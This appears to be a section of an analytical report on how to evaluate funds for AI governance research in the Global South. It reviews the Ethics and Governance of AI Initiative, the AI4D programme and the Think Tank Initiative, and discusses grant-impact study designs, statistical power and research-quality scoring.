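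Etulain, Barry and Horváth, of the consultancy Caribou Digital, evaluated the Initiative in 2022 for the Miami Foundation, which had managed the Initiative's money. They read more than 200 documents, mainly proposals, grant agreements and grantees' reports, and interviewed 25 grantees, 3 people from the host centres and 2 from outside organisations. Only 8 of the 37 grantees they surveyed replied. The Initiative had no written theory of change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct one after most of the money was gone.

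The fund paid about $23.3 million to 39 grantees, who produced more than 250 publications and worked on 21 software products. In a random sample of 45 academic papers, 15 had at least 100 citations and 14 had five or fewer. Fourteen grantees gave examples of informing companies or public bodies. Ten of the 39 linked a specific change in policy or practice to their work. Seven reported only outputs, but they had received only 6% of the money.

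The strength of the evidence for those ten links varies widely. Amazon added a test for bias to one of its cloud products after reading a paper from the Oxford Internet Institute, and published an article crediting the researchers. This is strong evidence because Amazon itself confirmed the influence. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used part of its $500,000 grant to hire a policy lawyer, who worked on a successful campaign for local bans on government face surveillance. The hiring shows how the grant could have contributed to the bans, although the ACLU also had other resources. Mozilla said its fellows had contributed to Twitter's and Pinterest's bans on political advertising, but admitted that direct attribution was difficult. Many other people were also pressing those companies to ban it.

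In their summary, Etulain and colleagues place all the public-sector changes in the United States, but in their detailed account they also credit grantees with influencing a Canadian government rule on automated decisions, the OECD's AI principles and the Red Cross's call for a ban on autonomous weapons. No grantee linked its work to a decision by a particular government in the Global South.

### What selection by invitation did

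The evaluators count six grantees outside the United States, two each in Britain, South America and Asia. They seem to have overlooked the University of Regina, in Canada. The four grantees from the Global South were ITS Rio in Brazil, Chequeado in Argentina, Tattle in India and Digital Asia Hub in Hong Kong, which the UN classes as developing. Together they received $555,021, or 2.4% of the money.

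The fund chose grantees in three ways, and the share of money that went to Southern grantees differed sharply between them. The shares below are calculated from the amounts that Etulain and colleagues list for each grantee.

| How the fund chose | Awards | Total | Average award | Southern grantees | Southern share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to Harvard and MIT | 5 | $14,482,436 | $2,896,000 | 0 | 0% |
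| Invitations through the director's and hosts' networks | 29 | $8,093,448 | $279,000 | 2 | 4.7% |
| Open call on AI and news | 7 | $750,000 | $107,000 | 2 | 23.3% |

For the network grants, the Initiative's director and the host centres approached organisations they knew because they wanted to move fast and avoid a formal process. Both Southern groups they invited had ties to the Berkman Klein Center, which had incubated Digital Asia Hub and ran a 2017 symposium on AI and inclusion with ITS Rio. The symposium brought together more than 170 people from over 40 countries, so some of Harvard's money supported Southern participation that a list of grantees doesn't show.

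By 2018 the organisers of the AI and the News Open Challenge were tired of hearing from the same kinds of applicant, according to *Initiative selects winners that use AI to combat media challenges* (Mulcahey, 2019). Their open call drew more than 500 applications, half of them from outside the United States (Berkman Klein Center, *Meet the 66 finalists in the AI and the News Open Challenge*, 2018). *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) describes the seven winning projects. Chequeado, a fact-checking organisation, would investigate automated decisions in Latin America, and Tattle would build tools for Indian fact-checkers dealing with rumours on WhatsApp.

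If Southern groups had received the same share of the network money as of the open-call money, they would have got about $1.9 million from it instead of $380,000. Two winners are too few to support a forecast, and every country has people who could apply for a grant on news. But the response to the open call shows that the fund's own network had missed many interested people. Opening the competition didn't remove the American advantage, since applicants from abroad sent half the proposals but won two of the seven grants.

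The open call also took up applicants' time. At 15 hours per application and $10 an hour, as assumed earlier for microgrants, 500 applications would have taken $75,000 worth of time, a tenth of the prize money.

The ten grantees that reported policy changes were the two host centres and eight organisations from the networks. None of the seven open-call winners reported any. This could be an argument for choosing grantees by invitation, but the invited groups received larger grants and included experienced campaigners such as the ACLU, while the open call was for experimental prototypes. The difference could also be due to chance. If each open-call winner had been as likely to report a change as a network award was (8 in 29), there would still have been about a one in ten chance that none of the seven did.

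Counting policies misses some effects of the open call. Tattle's founders left their jobs to work on it full time, and one told the evaluators that the grant had turned an open-source project into an organisation. Tattle received $100,000. The Markup, a new American investigative newsroom, received $750,000 by invitation, as much as all seven open-call winners combined. It later raised $25 million.

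Etulain and colleagues conclude that the Initiative could have done more for diversity. They advise future funders to survey the field before choosing anyone and to consider quotas or caps by country and type of institution. A survey would have cost little compared with a $23 million fund. A funder who needs to act quickly could also make a few grants by invitation and publish an open call the same day, while most of the money is still unspent.

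### How AI4D earned an A+

FCDO gave AI4D an overall A+ for the year to March 2025, which means that the programme's outputs moderately exceeded expectations. An A means that outputs met expectations, and an A++ that they substantially exceeded them. The table gives ten of the indicators behind the score.

| What FCDO counted | Target | Reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times policymakers took part in research | 20 | 66 | Substantially exceeded |
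| Publications for policymakers | 9 | 13 | Substantially exceeded |
| Engagements with senior policymakers | 22 | 22 | Met |
| Times African institutions' expertise was sought | 20 | 67 | Substantially exceeded |
| New policies or regulations informed | 11 | 11 | Met |
| Working papers and conference papers | 10 | 19 | Substantially exceeded |
| Peer-reviewed papers | None | 2 | Not scored |
| New or updated datasets | 3 | 6 | Moderately exceeded |
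| People trained in gender, equality, disability and inclusion | 85 | 85 | Met |
| AI innovations for health | 47 | 57 | Substantially exceeded |

The counts are based on outputs that grantees submit to IDRC. FCDO's programme lead and programme manager led the review, and a more senior member of their team checked it. FCDO and IDRC also jointly oversee the framework that contains the targets. The people running AI4D therefore set its targets and judged whether it had exceeded them. This is normal for an annual review, which mainly helps managers spot problems and adjust, but it gives them a reason to prefer targets they can beat.

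AI4D had 13 output indicators with targets. It beat ten, met three exactly and missed none, which suggests that the targets were low. FCDO recommends more realistic ones for working papers. If the target had been 25 papers, the same 19 would have counted as a failure. The ratings are also inconsistent. Producing twice as many datasets as planned "moderately" exceeded expectations, while producing 21% more health innovations than planned "substantially" exceeded them.

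Some targets may have been set after the results were known. FCDO reports 1,100 beneficiaries against a milestone of 1,100, and £950,000 of extra funding for innovations against a milestone of £950,000. Both are outcome measures, yet FCDO states in the same document that the programme set no outcome milestones that year because it was establishing baselines. Staff probably entered the first year's results as both the baselines and the milestones. The three output targets that AI4D met exactly might have been set in a similar way, or the work might have gone to plan.

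The score also depends on which results have targets. One output, which counts for 23% of the total score, is "high-quality" evidence on AI governance and its effects. It received an A+ based only on the number of working papers and conference papers. The two journal articles had no target, and IDRC had not yet assessed the quality of any publication.

During the year FCDO moved two indicators, policies informed and expertise sought, from the programme's outcomes to its outputs because, it said, AI4D's money contributed strongly to both. The move brought them into the annual score, which covers only outputs, although a change in a policy is closer to an outcome. FCDO names seven strategies that grantees helped draft, but it does not list the 11 policies or define "informed", so being consulted on a draft may have been enough. The 67 requests for expertise include citations by policymakers,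 so a single well-known researcher could account for several.

Some of the results also began before the British funding. The beneficiaries were using innovations from the first phase, and nearly half of the projects had carried over from it. FCDO can reasonably take credit for keeping good projects going, but the review does not isolate what FCDO's funding added.

An A+ therefore means AI4D produced more than its managers had planned. Estimating its effect would require comparing its results with what the same researchers and governments would have done without it.

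IDRC commissioned Genesis Analytics to evaluate the first phase in early 2024. Britain had announced its first contribution to the second phase the previous November, so the evaluation could influence that phase's design but not Britain's initial decision to fund it. According to FCDO's summary, Genesis saw AI4D as an early investor in African AI and a champion of its ethical use. It recommended coordination, which IDRC and FCDO now fund, as well as closer links with governments and companies and more research from the innovation networks. The advice was practical, and IDRC acted on much of it. FCDO's summary includes no figures on how much the first phase changed African research or policy.

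### Testing a tool and testing a fund

Funders can easily mistake an AI tool's good results for evidence that the programme that paid for it worked. In Ghana, a team with AI4D support trained a model on 25,344 recordings of mosquito wingbeats, and FCDO reports that it classifies the insects with 92% success. That figure does not show whether health officials will control mosquitoes better, or whether the team could have found the money elsewhere.

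The AI Evidence Alliance also pays for studies of tools rather than of the funds that support them. A typical trial would give a tutoring app to randomly chosen schools and compare their pupils' test scores with those at other schools. An education ministry could use the result to decide whether to buy the app, but IDRC could not tell from it whether its grant to the developers had made a difference, because another investor might have funded them instead.

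Conversely, a fund may be the only reason a tool exists, but a trial may find the tool useless. The fund then had an effect, but not one worth paying for. A policy unit or fellowship may produce no tool to test. Donors should therefore not count the Alliance's budget as money for evaluating funds like AI4D, and successful trials would provide no evidence about AI4D's policy hubs.

Case studies of tools chosen for their promise also cannot show how often similar projects fail. In 2024, for example, AI4D paid Caribou Digital to document promising uses of responsible AI, based on interviews with eight organisations. Other developers can learn from such a collection, but it does not show the failure rate. Caribou Digital had earlier evaluated the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which shows how small this field is. A funder who wants a blunt evaluation should consider hiring evaluators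 who do not expect more work from that funder.

### Ten years of core funding

IDRC managed the Think Tank Initiative for six donors from 2008 to 2019. It supported 43 policy institutes in 20 countries, mostly with core funding, on a budget of well over CAD 200 million. *External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative (TTI)* (Christoplos, Pain and colleagues, 2019) reports that each institute received between CAD 500,000 and almost CAD 2.5 million. These amounts probably cover only the second phase, from 2014, because even 43 grants of the largest size would total only about half the budget.

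The evaluators held three rounds of interviews over three years. They studied 13 institutes closely and, in the second round, interviewed the directors of all 43 institutes. The last round included more than 120 interviews, 37 of them with outside observers. The evaluators used contribution analysis, which involves setting out how a programme should lead to its results, then looking for evidence that each step happened while considering other causes. The programme's own monitoring data were too weak for a full numerical baseline, so they relied mainly on the first round of interviews and visits.

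Of the 40 institutes classified, about half had transformed themselves or grown quickly, a third had consolidated their position, and the rest were struggling to survive. Core funding let institutes that transformed themselves hire enough good researchers to widen their work. Those that consolidated could leave their endowments to grow while they repaired basic infrastructure, and those that were struggling could keep a minimum of staff. Institutes also reported that air conditioning and tea improved morale and made them more attractive to recruits.

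The experience of FUSADES, a think tank in El Salvador, shows why freedom over spending can matter for policy work. FUSADES had close relations with right-wing governments but lost its access when the left won power in 2009. With the Initiative's support, it survived by building alliances and addressing the public directly, which sometimes created demands that the government had to answer. A project grant for advising ministers would have been of little use after FUSADES lost access to them.

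The institutes valued core funding most, followed by advice from IDRC's regional programme officers, who knew them well and could discuss strategy or money in confidence. Training for groups of institutes had mixed results because their needs differed so much. In Latin America the Initiative encouraged a network of its 11 grantees to train one another. The network organised seven courses in 2016 but was largely inactive two years later. A new AI fund should probably hire one experienced adviser before it pays for a training network.

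Ten years of core funding did not make most institutes financially secure. IDRC's ratings of financial risk improved for four of the 43, worsened for four and stayed the same for 35. Christoplos and colleagues suggest that an unchanged rating may count as success, because other funding had become harder to find. They may be right, but showing this would require a comparison with similar institutes that did not receive the grant. Either way, AI4D should not expect its policy hubs to support themselves when its current phase ends after five years.

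The evaluators reviewed a small selection of publications and judged about half to be good or high quality and the rest acceptable. The most common weakness was a poor description of methods. They also found no verifiable evidence that another funding model would have worked as well as core funding. This supports core funding less than it may seem to, because the Initiative did not give comparable institutes project grants of the same size, so there was also no evidence that such grants would have worked worse.

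The results for policy were modest. The evaluators sorted case studies of particular research projects by what had come of them:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 2 |
| Part of a continuing policy debate | 6 |
| Greater general awareness of the evidence | 2 |
| Material for civil society campaigns | 2 |
| Doubt that evidence would have much influence | 2 |
| No actual influence so far | 5 |

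Two of 19 is well below the one in four that the AI ethics fund reported, but the figures measure different things. The Think Tank Initiative's evaluators started with a piece of research and asked what had followed. A grantee of the ethics fund could pick its best result from everything it had done under the grant, and starting from successes tends to produce a more flattering picture. Evaluators of the Think Tank Initiative's first phase collected 65 "Stories of Change" from people involved in it and checked them in meetings, interviews and workshops with 17 grantees, according to CIPPEC's *Final Report of the External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative*. Such checks can remove false stories, but projects that changed nothing are still missing because they had no story. A funder should ask evaluators to draw a random sample of grants and trace what followed from each.

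Christoplos and colleagues argue that counting policy victories is the wrong test because politics determines most decisions and an institute that pursues victories may lose its reputation for independence. They instead assessed "positioning", meaning whether an institute had the credibility, contacts and communication skills to take part in debates, and found that the Initiative had improved it. Positioning is a fairer test because institutes have more control over it, but an institute can be respected and well connected for a decade without changing a decision. Positioning would be a good substitute for counting victories if institutes that improved it later had more influence, but the evaluators did not have the data to test that.

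The Initiative had surveyed people in each country's policy community three times, and their views of the 13 institutes in the sample did not match the evaluators' own assessments of change. The evaluators suggest that the respondents valued different qualities or remembered older work. The evaluators' assessments may also have been too favourable. They acknowledge relying heavily on the institutes' own perceptions of their research quality and influence, although they found most of the institutes frank and self-critical. Officials probably know better than an institute's director whether ministries use its research.

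### What would have happened without the grants

These evaluations can show that grantees worked hard, that some officials and companies used the results, and sometimes how a grant made that possible. But none had a comparison group, such as similar organisations that applied and were turned down, so they can't show how much of this would have happened without the funding.

The AI ethics fund spent about $2.3 million for each of the ten grantees that linked a change to its work. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, because several of the ten were established organisations that campaign successfully with or without a particular grant. If four of the ten would have achieved their change anyway, the fund spent $3.9 million for each of the remaining six. If eight would have, it spent $11.7 million for each of the remaining two. A donor cannot tell from the evaluation which of these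 figures is closest to the truth.

AI4D raises the same problem on a larger scale, because many African governments were starting to write AI strategies at the time and would have consulted someone anyway. AI4D's researchers may have greatly improved the strategies, or may have taken the place of equally good advisers from a university or the UN. Likewise, the Think Tank Initiative chose some institutes, especially in South Asia, because they were already strong, and strong institutes often grow without help.

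Evaluators who look only at grantees can also miss losses elsewhere. Several think tanks used their core funding to offer salaries that attracted senior researchers, but the evaluators did not measure where these recruits came from. The country as a whole may have gained little if they came from local universities, which would have lost the expertise the think tanks gained, but it did benefit if they returned from abroad or would otherwise have left the country.

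The evaluations may also understate the funds' effects. Some technology companies act on grantees' advice without acknowledging it, and confidentiality agreements stop the grantees from mentioning it. Meedan, which develops fact-checking software, told Etulain and colleagues that companies had changed policies because of its work and that such effects went underreported. Research can also influence a law after the evaluation has ended.

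The ethics fund did have a possible comparison group. Its open call had 66 finalists and seven winners, but the evaluators did not follow the other 59 teams. Finding out how many of them had built their tools anyway would have given the funders some idea of what their $750,000 had added. The comparison would have been imperfect, since the judges presumably had good reasons for preferring the winners.

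## Measuring whether research output changed

Funders try to choose applicants who will do well, and such applicants would often do well without a grant. If a fund counts only its grantees' papers, the count therefore reflects both how well the fund chose and what its money added.

A fund that tracks only the teams it supports cannot tell how much their output would have grown without the grant. In an invented example, funded teams each publish 1.0 paper a year before the grant and 2.0 a year afterwards. Teams that narrowly missed a grant go from 1.0 to 1.7 over the same years, because the field is growing and some of them find money elsewhere. If the funded teams would have grown at the same rate without the grant, it added 0.3 papers per team per year, not 1.0. If the grant cost $30,000 per team per year, each extra paper cost $100,000, not $30,000.

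Without data on rejected applicants, a funder also cannot check its reviewers' judgment, because, as Wang notes, the few low scorers it funds anyway are not a random sample. A fund should therefore ask every applicant, before the decision, for permission to look up their work several years later.

### Comparing changes over time

The example above compares funded and unfunded applicants before and after the funding decision, a method economists call difference-in-differences. An evaluator calculates the change in each group's average output after the decision, then subtracts the unfunded group's change from the funded group's. This requires the date of each decision and both groups' publication records for several years before and after it.

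Funded and unfunded applicants can start at different levels of output, but the key assumption is that their output would have changed by the same amount without the grants. That would be false if reviewers favoured teams whose output was already rising faster, for example because those teams had just hired two researchers. An evaluator can check for this by running the same comparison on years before anyone received a grant, when the estimated effect should be zero. Matching each funded applicant with unfunded ones of similar age, field and past output also helps, but it can't correct for differences in ambition or anything else that nobody recorded.

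### Comparing applicants near the cut-off

An applicant ranked just above the funding line probably differs little from one ranked just below it. A regression discontinuity design uses this fact in three steps:

1. Plot every applicant's later output against their review score.
2. Fit one line through the applicants above the cut-off and another through those below it.
3. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. This is the estimated effect of the grant.

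The funder has to keep every score, the cut-off for each round and a record of who was funded. The key assumption is that nothing except the chance of a grant changes abruptly at the cut-off. This assumption fails if staff move favoured applicants above the cut-off, so evaluators check whether applicants cluster just above it and whether their age or past output changes abruptly there.

Funders often make exceptions to the ranking. When they do, the evaluator can use what economists call a fuzzy design, which divides the jump in output at the line by the jump in the chance of being funded. If output rises by 0.2 papers at the line and the chance of a grant rises from 20% to 70%, the estimated effect of a grant is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4 papers. This method measures the effect only for borderline applicants, so evaluators learn little from it about the top-ranked university or about groups that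 the eligibility rules kept out.

Poor records weaken this method even at a large agency. Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani (2023), in *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines*, lacked complete information on which panel had judged each application to Norway's research council, so they had to estimate each programme's yearly cut-off from the grades of the applications it funded. A small fund can avoid this problem by recording in a spreadsheet which panel judged each application.

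### Comparing winners and losers of a lottery

If a fund picks grantees by lottery from applicants who meet its quality bar, an evaluator can follow all the entrants for the same number of years and compare the average research output of winners and losers. Winners whose grants later fell through still count as winners, because excluding them would make the fund look more effective than it was. The comparison needs only the list of entrants, the lottery result and later output, although data on earlier output makes the estimate more precise.

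The key assumption is that the funder followed the draw and can find outcomes equally well for winners and losers. Losers can be hard to trace. In *The Impact of Funding on Research Collaboration*, Ubfal and Maffioli (2010) had survey answers about research agreements from only 32 of the 105 unfunded Argentine researchers in their main sample. Public records are safer than surveys, though a small payment might persuade more losers to answer a survey.

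A graded lottery also works, but the evaluator has to account for applicants' different chances of winning. Applicants who were certain to win or lose can't be used in the comparison.

Goldberg and colleagues list Austrian, Irish and Swedish agencies among the many funders that have adopted partial lotteries, often to save reviewers time. These agencies could fairly compare applicants who won a lottery with those who lost. But none of the studies of grant effects described below used a lottery. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, a Russian study that also reviewed earlier work, reported no randomised evidence on whether grants raise productivity.

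### What research grants achieved elsewhere

The best evidence comes from programmes that fund science in general. *The Impact of National Research Funds* (Benavente, Crespi and colleagues, 2012) compared applicants near the cut-off at FONDECYT, Chile's main science fund. *Money for Science?* (Chudnovsky, López and colleagues, 2008) used a before-and-after comparison for Argentina's fund, FONCYT. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) examined emergency grants that George Soros financed after the Soviet Union collapsed. Adda and colleagues' Norwegian study is the most recent of the five.

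| Programme | Sample | Extra papers from a grant | Quality of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1988–1997 | 886 funded researchers, 2,257 unfunded | About 2 in six years | No clear change in citations |
| Argentina, 1998–1999 | 218 funded, 105 unfunded in the sample Ubfal and Maffioli used | About 1 | Journals with higher impact factors |
| US health grants, 1980–2000 | All applications for standard NIH grants | 1 in five years, a rise of 7% | Some increase in citations |
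| Norway, 2011–2018 | 6,665 researchers, of whom 3,051 won a grant | 5.1 articles in three years | Higher overall, but not in every field |
| Former Soviet Union | Programme funded over 28,000 scientists | More than doubled | – |

Benavente and colleagues' estimate of two extra papers per grant is less certain than it looks. It comes from their most cautious method, which assumes that the ranking alone decided who was funded, though their own graphs show that FONDECYT made exceptions. When they allowed for this, their estimates ranged from 3.0 to 14.0 papers, with much more uncertainty, and the highest was not statistically significant. An earlier evaluation of the same fund, also called *The Impact of National Research Funds* (2007), applied a cut-off comparison to projects submitted between 1988 and 1995 and found no significant impact. Chilean grants probably did lead to more papers, but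 the evidence is too uncertain to use "two per grant" as a benchmark.

Benavente and colleagues also excluded some of the most successful researchers from the Chilean sample, namely those who were rejected at first but funded later and grantees who won another grant within six years. Excluding the first group makes unfunded researchers look weaker, and excluding the second makes funded researchers look weaker, so the overall bias could go either way.

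In Ubfal and Maffioli's Argentine sample, the average for funded researchers rose from 1.74 papers to 1.94, while the average for unfunded researchers fell from 1.07 to 1.02. Comparing the groups only after the grants would suggest an effect of 0.92 papers, but subtracting the unfunded group's change from the funded group's gives 0.25. These appear to be yearly averages, so over five years the effect would be about 1.25 papers, close to the one extra paper that Benavente and colleagues attribute to the Argentine study. Both groups had passed the quality test, and the fund turned down the second because it was short of money. But the funded proposals had averaged 8.28 in peer review and the others 6.83, so the groups were not equally promising.

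Correcting for selection can raise the estimate. Funded Norwegian applicants published 3.0 more articles than unfunded ones, but Adda and colleagues' cut-off comparison gives an effect of 5.1 articles. The effect is larger possibly because the cut-off method covers only applicants whose funding depended on their score, and they may have benefited more than average. The 5.1 estimate could also be too high by chance.

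#### Why the effects differ so much

The alternatives open to losing applicants probably explain much of the variation. An American scientist who misses an NIH grant can apply elsewhere, and Jacob and Lefgren think competition among funders accounts for the small effect. The grants they studied were worth about $1.7 million each and led to one extra paper. The difference was small because losing applicants found ways to publish nearly as much, and it doesn't measure the total output or value of the funded research.

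Norway's research council is the country's main funder in every field, and FONDECYT was practically the only national source of funding for Chilean science at the time. In both countries, a grant raised output by roughly 60% of the unfunded group's average. Grants more than doubled the output of Soviet scientists, who had lost most of their state funding. But grants do not always raise output where other funding is scarce. The Russian study found that presidential grants for young medical scientists had no effect on articles, citations or doctoral dissertations.

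An inclusion fund's results should therefore depend on whom it funds. A provincial digital-rights group with no other donor is closer to the Chilean case, while a well-known institute with five donors is closer to the American one. The institute might well publish more than the group after a grant, but the grant would probably have added less to its output.

#### More papers or better ones

Benavente and colleagues suggest two reasons why Chilean grants raised the number of papers but not citations. The grants averaged about $50,000 per project, enough for assistants and conferences but perhaps not for a better laboratory or large surveys. FONDECYT also required researchers to show that they had submitted work to an indexed journal before it would close a project, but did not reward them when others used their results.

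The Chile study may also have missed an improvement because it could calculate citations per paper only for researchers with at least one indexed paper. These researchers made up 52% of the funded group and 36% of the unfunded one. If grants helped some people publish for the first time, their less-cited papers would have lowered the funded group's average even if everyone else's work had improved. The index also covered mainly English-language journals, so it missed much work in Spanish.

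Research on education and society is closer to AI governance than medicine is, but the evidence on how grants affect it conflicts. Adda and colleagues found that grants in the humanities and social sciences raised the number of publications but not their quality. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) reports that American education researchers published more after federal grants, but citations per paper tended to fall. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), however, compared funded and unfunded Swiss applicants with similar scores and found the largest citation gains in the humanities and social sciences.

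#### Who gains, and who works with whom

The studies also disagree about age. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the largest benefit among young researchers, but in Norway the effect was smaller for those with less than ten years of experience. A fund cannot use this research to justify favouring or avoiding newcomers.

Ubfal and Maffioli examined whether Argentine grants increased collaboration by counting each researcher's co-authors within a set of 768 Argentine scientists. The average rose from 0.49 to 0.53 for funded researchers and fell from 0.30 to 0.20 for the others, which gives an effect of 0.14. Most of this comes from the decline among unfunded researchers, so the grants may have preserved collaborations more than they created them. The gains were concentrated among people with the most co-authors. To connect isolated researchers, an inclusion fund might need to pay for introductions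 and joint work as well as research.

Ubfal and Maffioli tested their method on the years before the grants and found no significant effect, as expected if the method was sound. But the test was too imprecise to rule out a false effect as large as the one they reported. Their count also excluded foreign co-authors, who are very important to many research groups in the Global South.

#### How far this carries over to AI governance

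These studies make it plausible that grants increase the number of papers where money is scarce, but they do not provide a reliable estimate of the effect on an AI policy unit. FONCYT's grants could not pay researchers' salaries, and applicants needed a permanent income from their institution. A new think tank whose whole staff depends on a grant might gain far more, or might collapse when the grant ends. The Soviet scientists in Ganguli's study were already trained and lacked only money, whereas many places that lack funding for AI governance also lack experienced researchers.

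Research cited by Benavente and colleagues found that increases in science budgets had their largest effect on publications and citations five to six years later. Policy papers usually appear faster than laboratory results, but a project that AI4D funded in 2025 might not have its full effect on journal articles until 2030, after the current phase has ended. FCDO or IDRC would have to set aside money now to measure that effect then.

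### How many applicants an evaluation needs

Most inclusion funds are too small to measure their own effect on output. The smallest effect that a simple comparison can reliably detect is about

2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) standard deviations,

where *n*₁ is the number of funded applicants and *n*₂ the number of unfunded ones. A standard deviation measures how widely applicants' results are spread. The 2.8 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% chance of declaring an effect when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size if it is real.

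The Pulitzer Center's 2025 microgrants had 13 winners and 147 unsuccessful applicants. With groups of those sizes, the smallest effect an evaluator could expect to detect is 0.81 standard deviations. If applicants' output over the following years had a standard deviation of two papers, each grant would need to add about 1.6 papers, which is a large effect for $4,000. Finding more unsuccessful applicants would not help much, because with only 13 winners the smallest detectable effect can never fall below 0.78. Following 39 unsuccessful applicants instead of all 147 would raise it only to 0.90 and save the evaluator a great deal of work.

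The Chilean effect of two extra papers suggests what size of effect is realistic. With a standard deviation of 12.3, it is about 0.16 standard deviations. A lottery would need about 610 winners and 610 losers to detect an effect that small. It might need fewer, because the standard deviation was inflated by a few extremely prolific researchers whom Benavente and colleagues removed before estimating the effect. Even so, few inclusion funds will make hundreds of grants.

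Pooling lotteries across funds does more than anything else to make smaller effects detectable. The smallest effect that a lottery with 20 winners and 20 losers can detect is 0.89 standard deviations, and pooling five such lotteries lowers this to 0.40. Each fund would run its own draw, but all five would have to measure the same outcomes after the same number of years, and the result would be an average across the funds. The AI4D Funders Collaborative would be a natural organiser, since its members already coordinate their funding.

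| Comparison | Funded | Unfunded | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulitzer Center microgrants | 13 | 147 | 0.81 |
| One lottery | 20 | 20 | 0.89 |
| Five pooled lotteries | 100 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Five pooled lotteries, adjusted for earlier output | 100 | 100 | 0.28 |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.7 between applicants' output before and after the draw. Earlier output then predicts much of the difference between applicants' later output, and adjusting for it makes the grant's effect easier to detect. Collecting a publication list from each applicant costs much less than recruiting hundreds more applicants.

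The formula assumes that the two groups were alike at the start, as they are in a lottery. The Pulitzer Center did not choose by lot, so 0.81 is optimistic. A cut-off comparison needs nearly three times as many people as a lottery if half the applicants win, their scores follow a bell curve and output rises steadily with the score. With 100 winners and 100 losers, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.66, compared with 0.40 in a lottery.

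Small evaluations can miss real effects or exaggerate them. Suppose the microgrants had a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. An evaluator would usually find nothing significant, and the funder might wrongly conclude that the grants had failed. But a positive estimate would have to reach about 0.57 standard deviations to be significant, nearly three times the true effect. A significant positive result from a fund of this size would therefore almost certainly exaggerate the effect. A funder with a dozen grantees should spend its evaluation money on tracing what happened to a few randomly chosen grants, and contribute its applicant data to a pool.

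### What to count besides papers

Journal articles are the wrong measure for some grants. The Pulitzer Center's winners planned workshops for Indonesian lawyers, an online repository on data centres in the Mexican state of Querétaro, and an illustrated magazine for young Nigerians. Most of these projects would score close to zero on a count of papers, however good they were.

Lead authorship is a rough sign of whether Southern researchers direct the work. A fund should count the papers on which they are first or last author and compare that number with the same count for unfunded applicants.

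Later funding shows whether other donors value a group. FCDO plans to track the additional money that AI4D's innovations attract, but to judge AI4D's effect it would also need figures for similar innovations that AI4D did not support. Even if the supported innovations attracted more, the first grant may have made the teams better or only made them look safer to the next funder. A fund might therefore prefer to track later income from sources that do not ask about past grants, such as paid training or consulting.

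Careers may matter more than anything a team publishes during the grant. Ganguli found that the Soros grants led scientists to stay in science, with lasting effects. An AI fund could check after five years whether applicants still work on AI governance or safety, in which country and at what level. Someone who becomes a regulator should count as a success, even though they will probably stop publishing.

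The number of people who used a dataset is more informative than the number of downloads, since one user can download it ten times. To find users, the fund could look for papers that analyse the data, or ask developers whether they used it to test a model before release. A dataset of harmful prompts in Amharic might have only two users, but it would be valuable if both were large AI companies that fixed the problems it revealed.

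Training other researchers is also an output worth measuring. *The impact of ex-ante subsidies to researchers on researchers' productivity*, a study of grants in a developing country, used applicants' electronic CVs to measure papers, technical work, further education and the training of other researchers. It found some benefits, but several depended on the estimation method. A fund could ask all applicants for a CV in a standard format and request an update five years later.

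Adding measures also makes it more likely that a grant will appear to succeed by chance. If a grant has no effect on any of ten unrelated measures, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The funder should therefore choose one or two main outcomes before the awards and publish that choice. It can report results on the others as leads for further research.

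### Judging quality with Research Quality Plus

FCDO scored AI4D's output of "high-quality" evidence by counting papers, but IDRC has its own method for judging quality. IDRC developed Research Quality Plus (RQ+) in the 2010s because it thought that citations and conventional peer review undervalued research meant for use in a particular place. Reviewers rate a study on four dimensions:

- **Integrity:** whether the methods are sound and suit the question.
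- **Legitimacy:** whether the researchers dealt fairly with the people affected, considered possible harm and took account of local knowledge.
- **Importance:** whether the work is original and relevant to its intended users.
- **Positioning for use:** whether those users can get the findings in time and in a form they can act on.

Reviewers score research from 1 to 8, using a written description of each level. They separately record conditions that affected the work, such as scarce data, a hostile political climate or a team that was still learning. For example, a test of chatbot safety in Hausa could score well on importance but poorly on integrity if its raters disagreed about which answers were dangerous. It would lose marks for positioning if no developer could run it.

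In *Nature* in 2018, Jean Lebel, then IDRC's president, and his colleague Robert McLean reported results for 170 studies that IDRC had funded. Rigorous studies tended to be more useful, and projects that emphasised training tended to be more rigorous. This suggests that inclusion funds don't have to sacrifice quality to train new researchers.

The link between rigour and usefulness is only limited evidence that the method is valid, because reviewers who admire a study may mark it highly on every dimension, which would be enough to produce the link. IDRC also designed the scale and commissioned the ratings of its own grantees. A stronger test would be to check whether scores predict later use of the studies by people who never saw the scores, and whether two sets of reviewers give the same study similar marks. Because IDRC funded all 170 studies, even perfect scores could not show that the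 funding improved them.

RQ+ would be more useful to a fund if reviewers rated work by funded and unfunded applicants without knowing which was which. If a lottery had 40 entrants and two reviewers each spent four hours on one study per entrant, the reviews would take 320 hours and cost $12,800 at an assumed $40 an hour. A small fund might find this expensive, but five funds could together rate a random sample of their applicants' studies. Some judgements, especially on legitimacy, require interviews with people who took part in the research, so the cost could be higher.

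### When AI writes the papers

Paper counts were a rough measure of research effort when a paper took months to write. AI tools can now draft a passable paper in a small fraction of the time, so a team can publish more without learning much more. A fund that compares its grantees' output in 2023 and 2027 will partly measure the spread of these tools. Unfunded applicants use the tools too, so comparing grantees with them removes the part of the increase that both groups share.

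A lottery does not remove differences that the grant itself creates. If a funder pays for better AI tools or sets a target of three papers, grantees may produce more papers of little substance than losing teams. The grant would then raise the paper count, perhaps without adding to knowledge. AI tools can also widen the gap between the most and least prolific teams. If the standard deviation rises from two papers to four, the smallest effect that five pooled lotteries can detect rises from 0.8 papers to 1.6.

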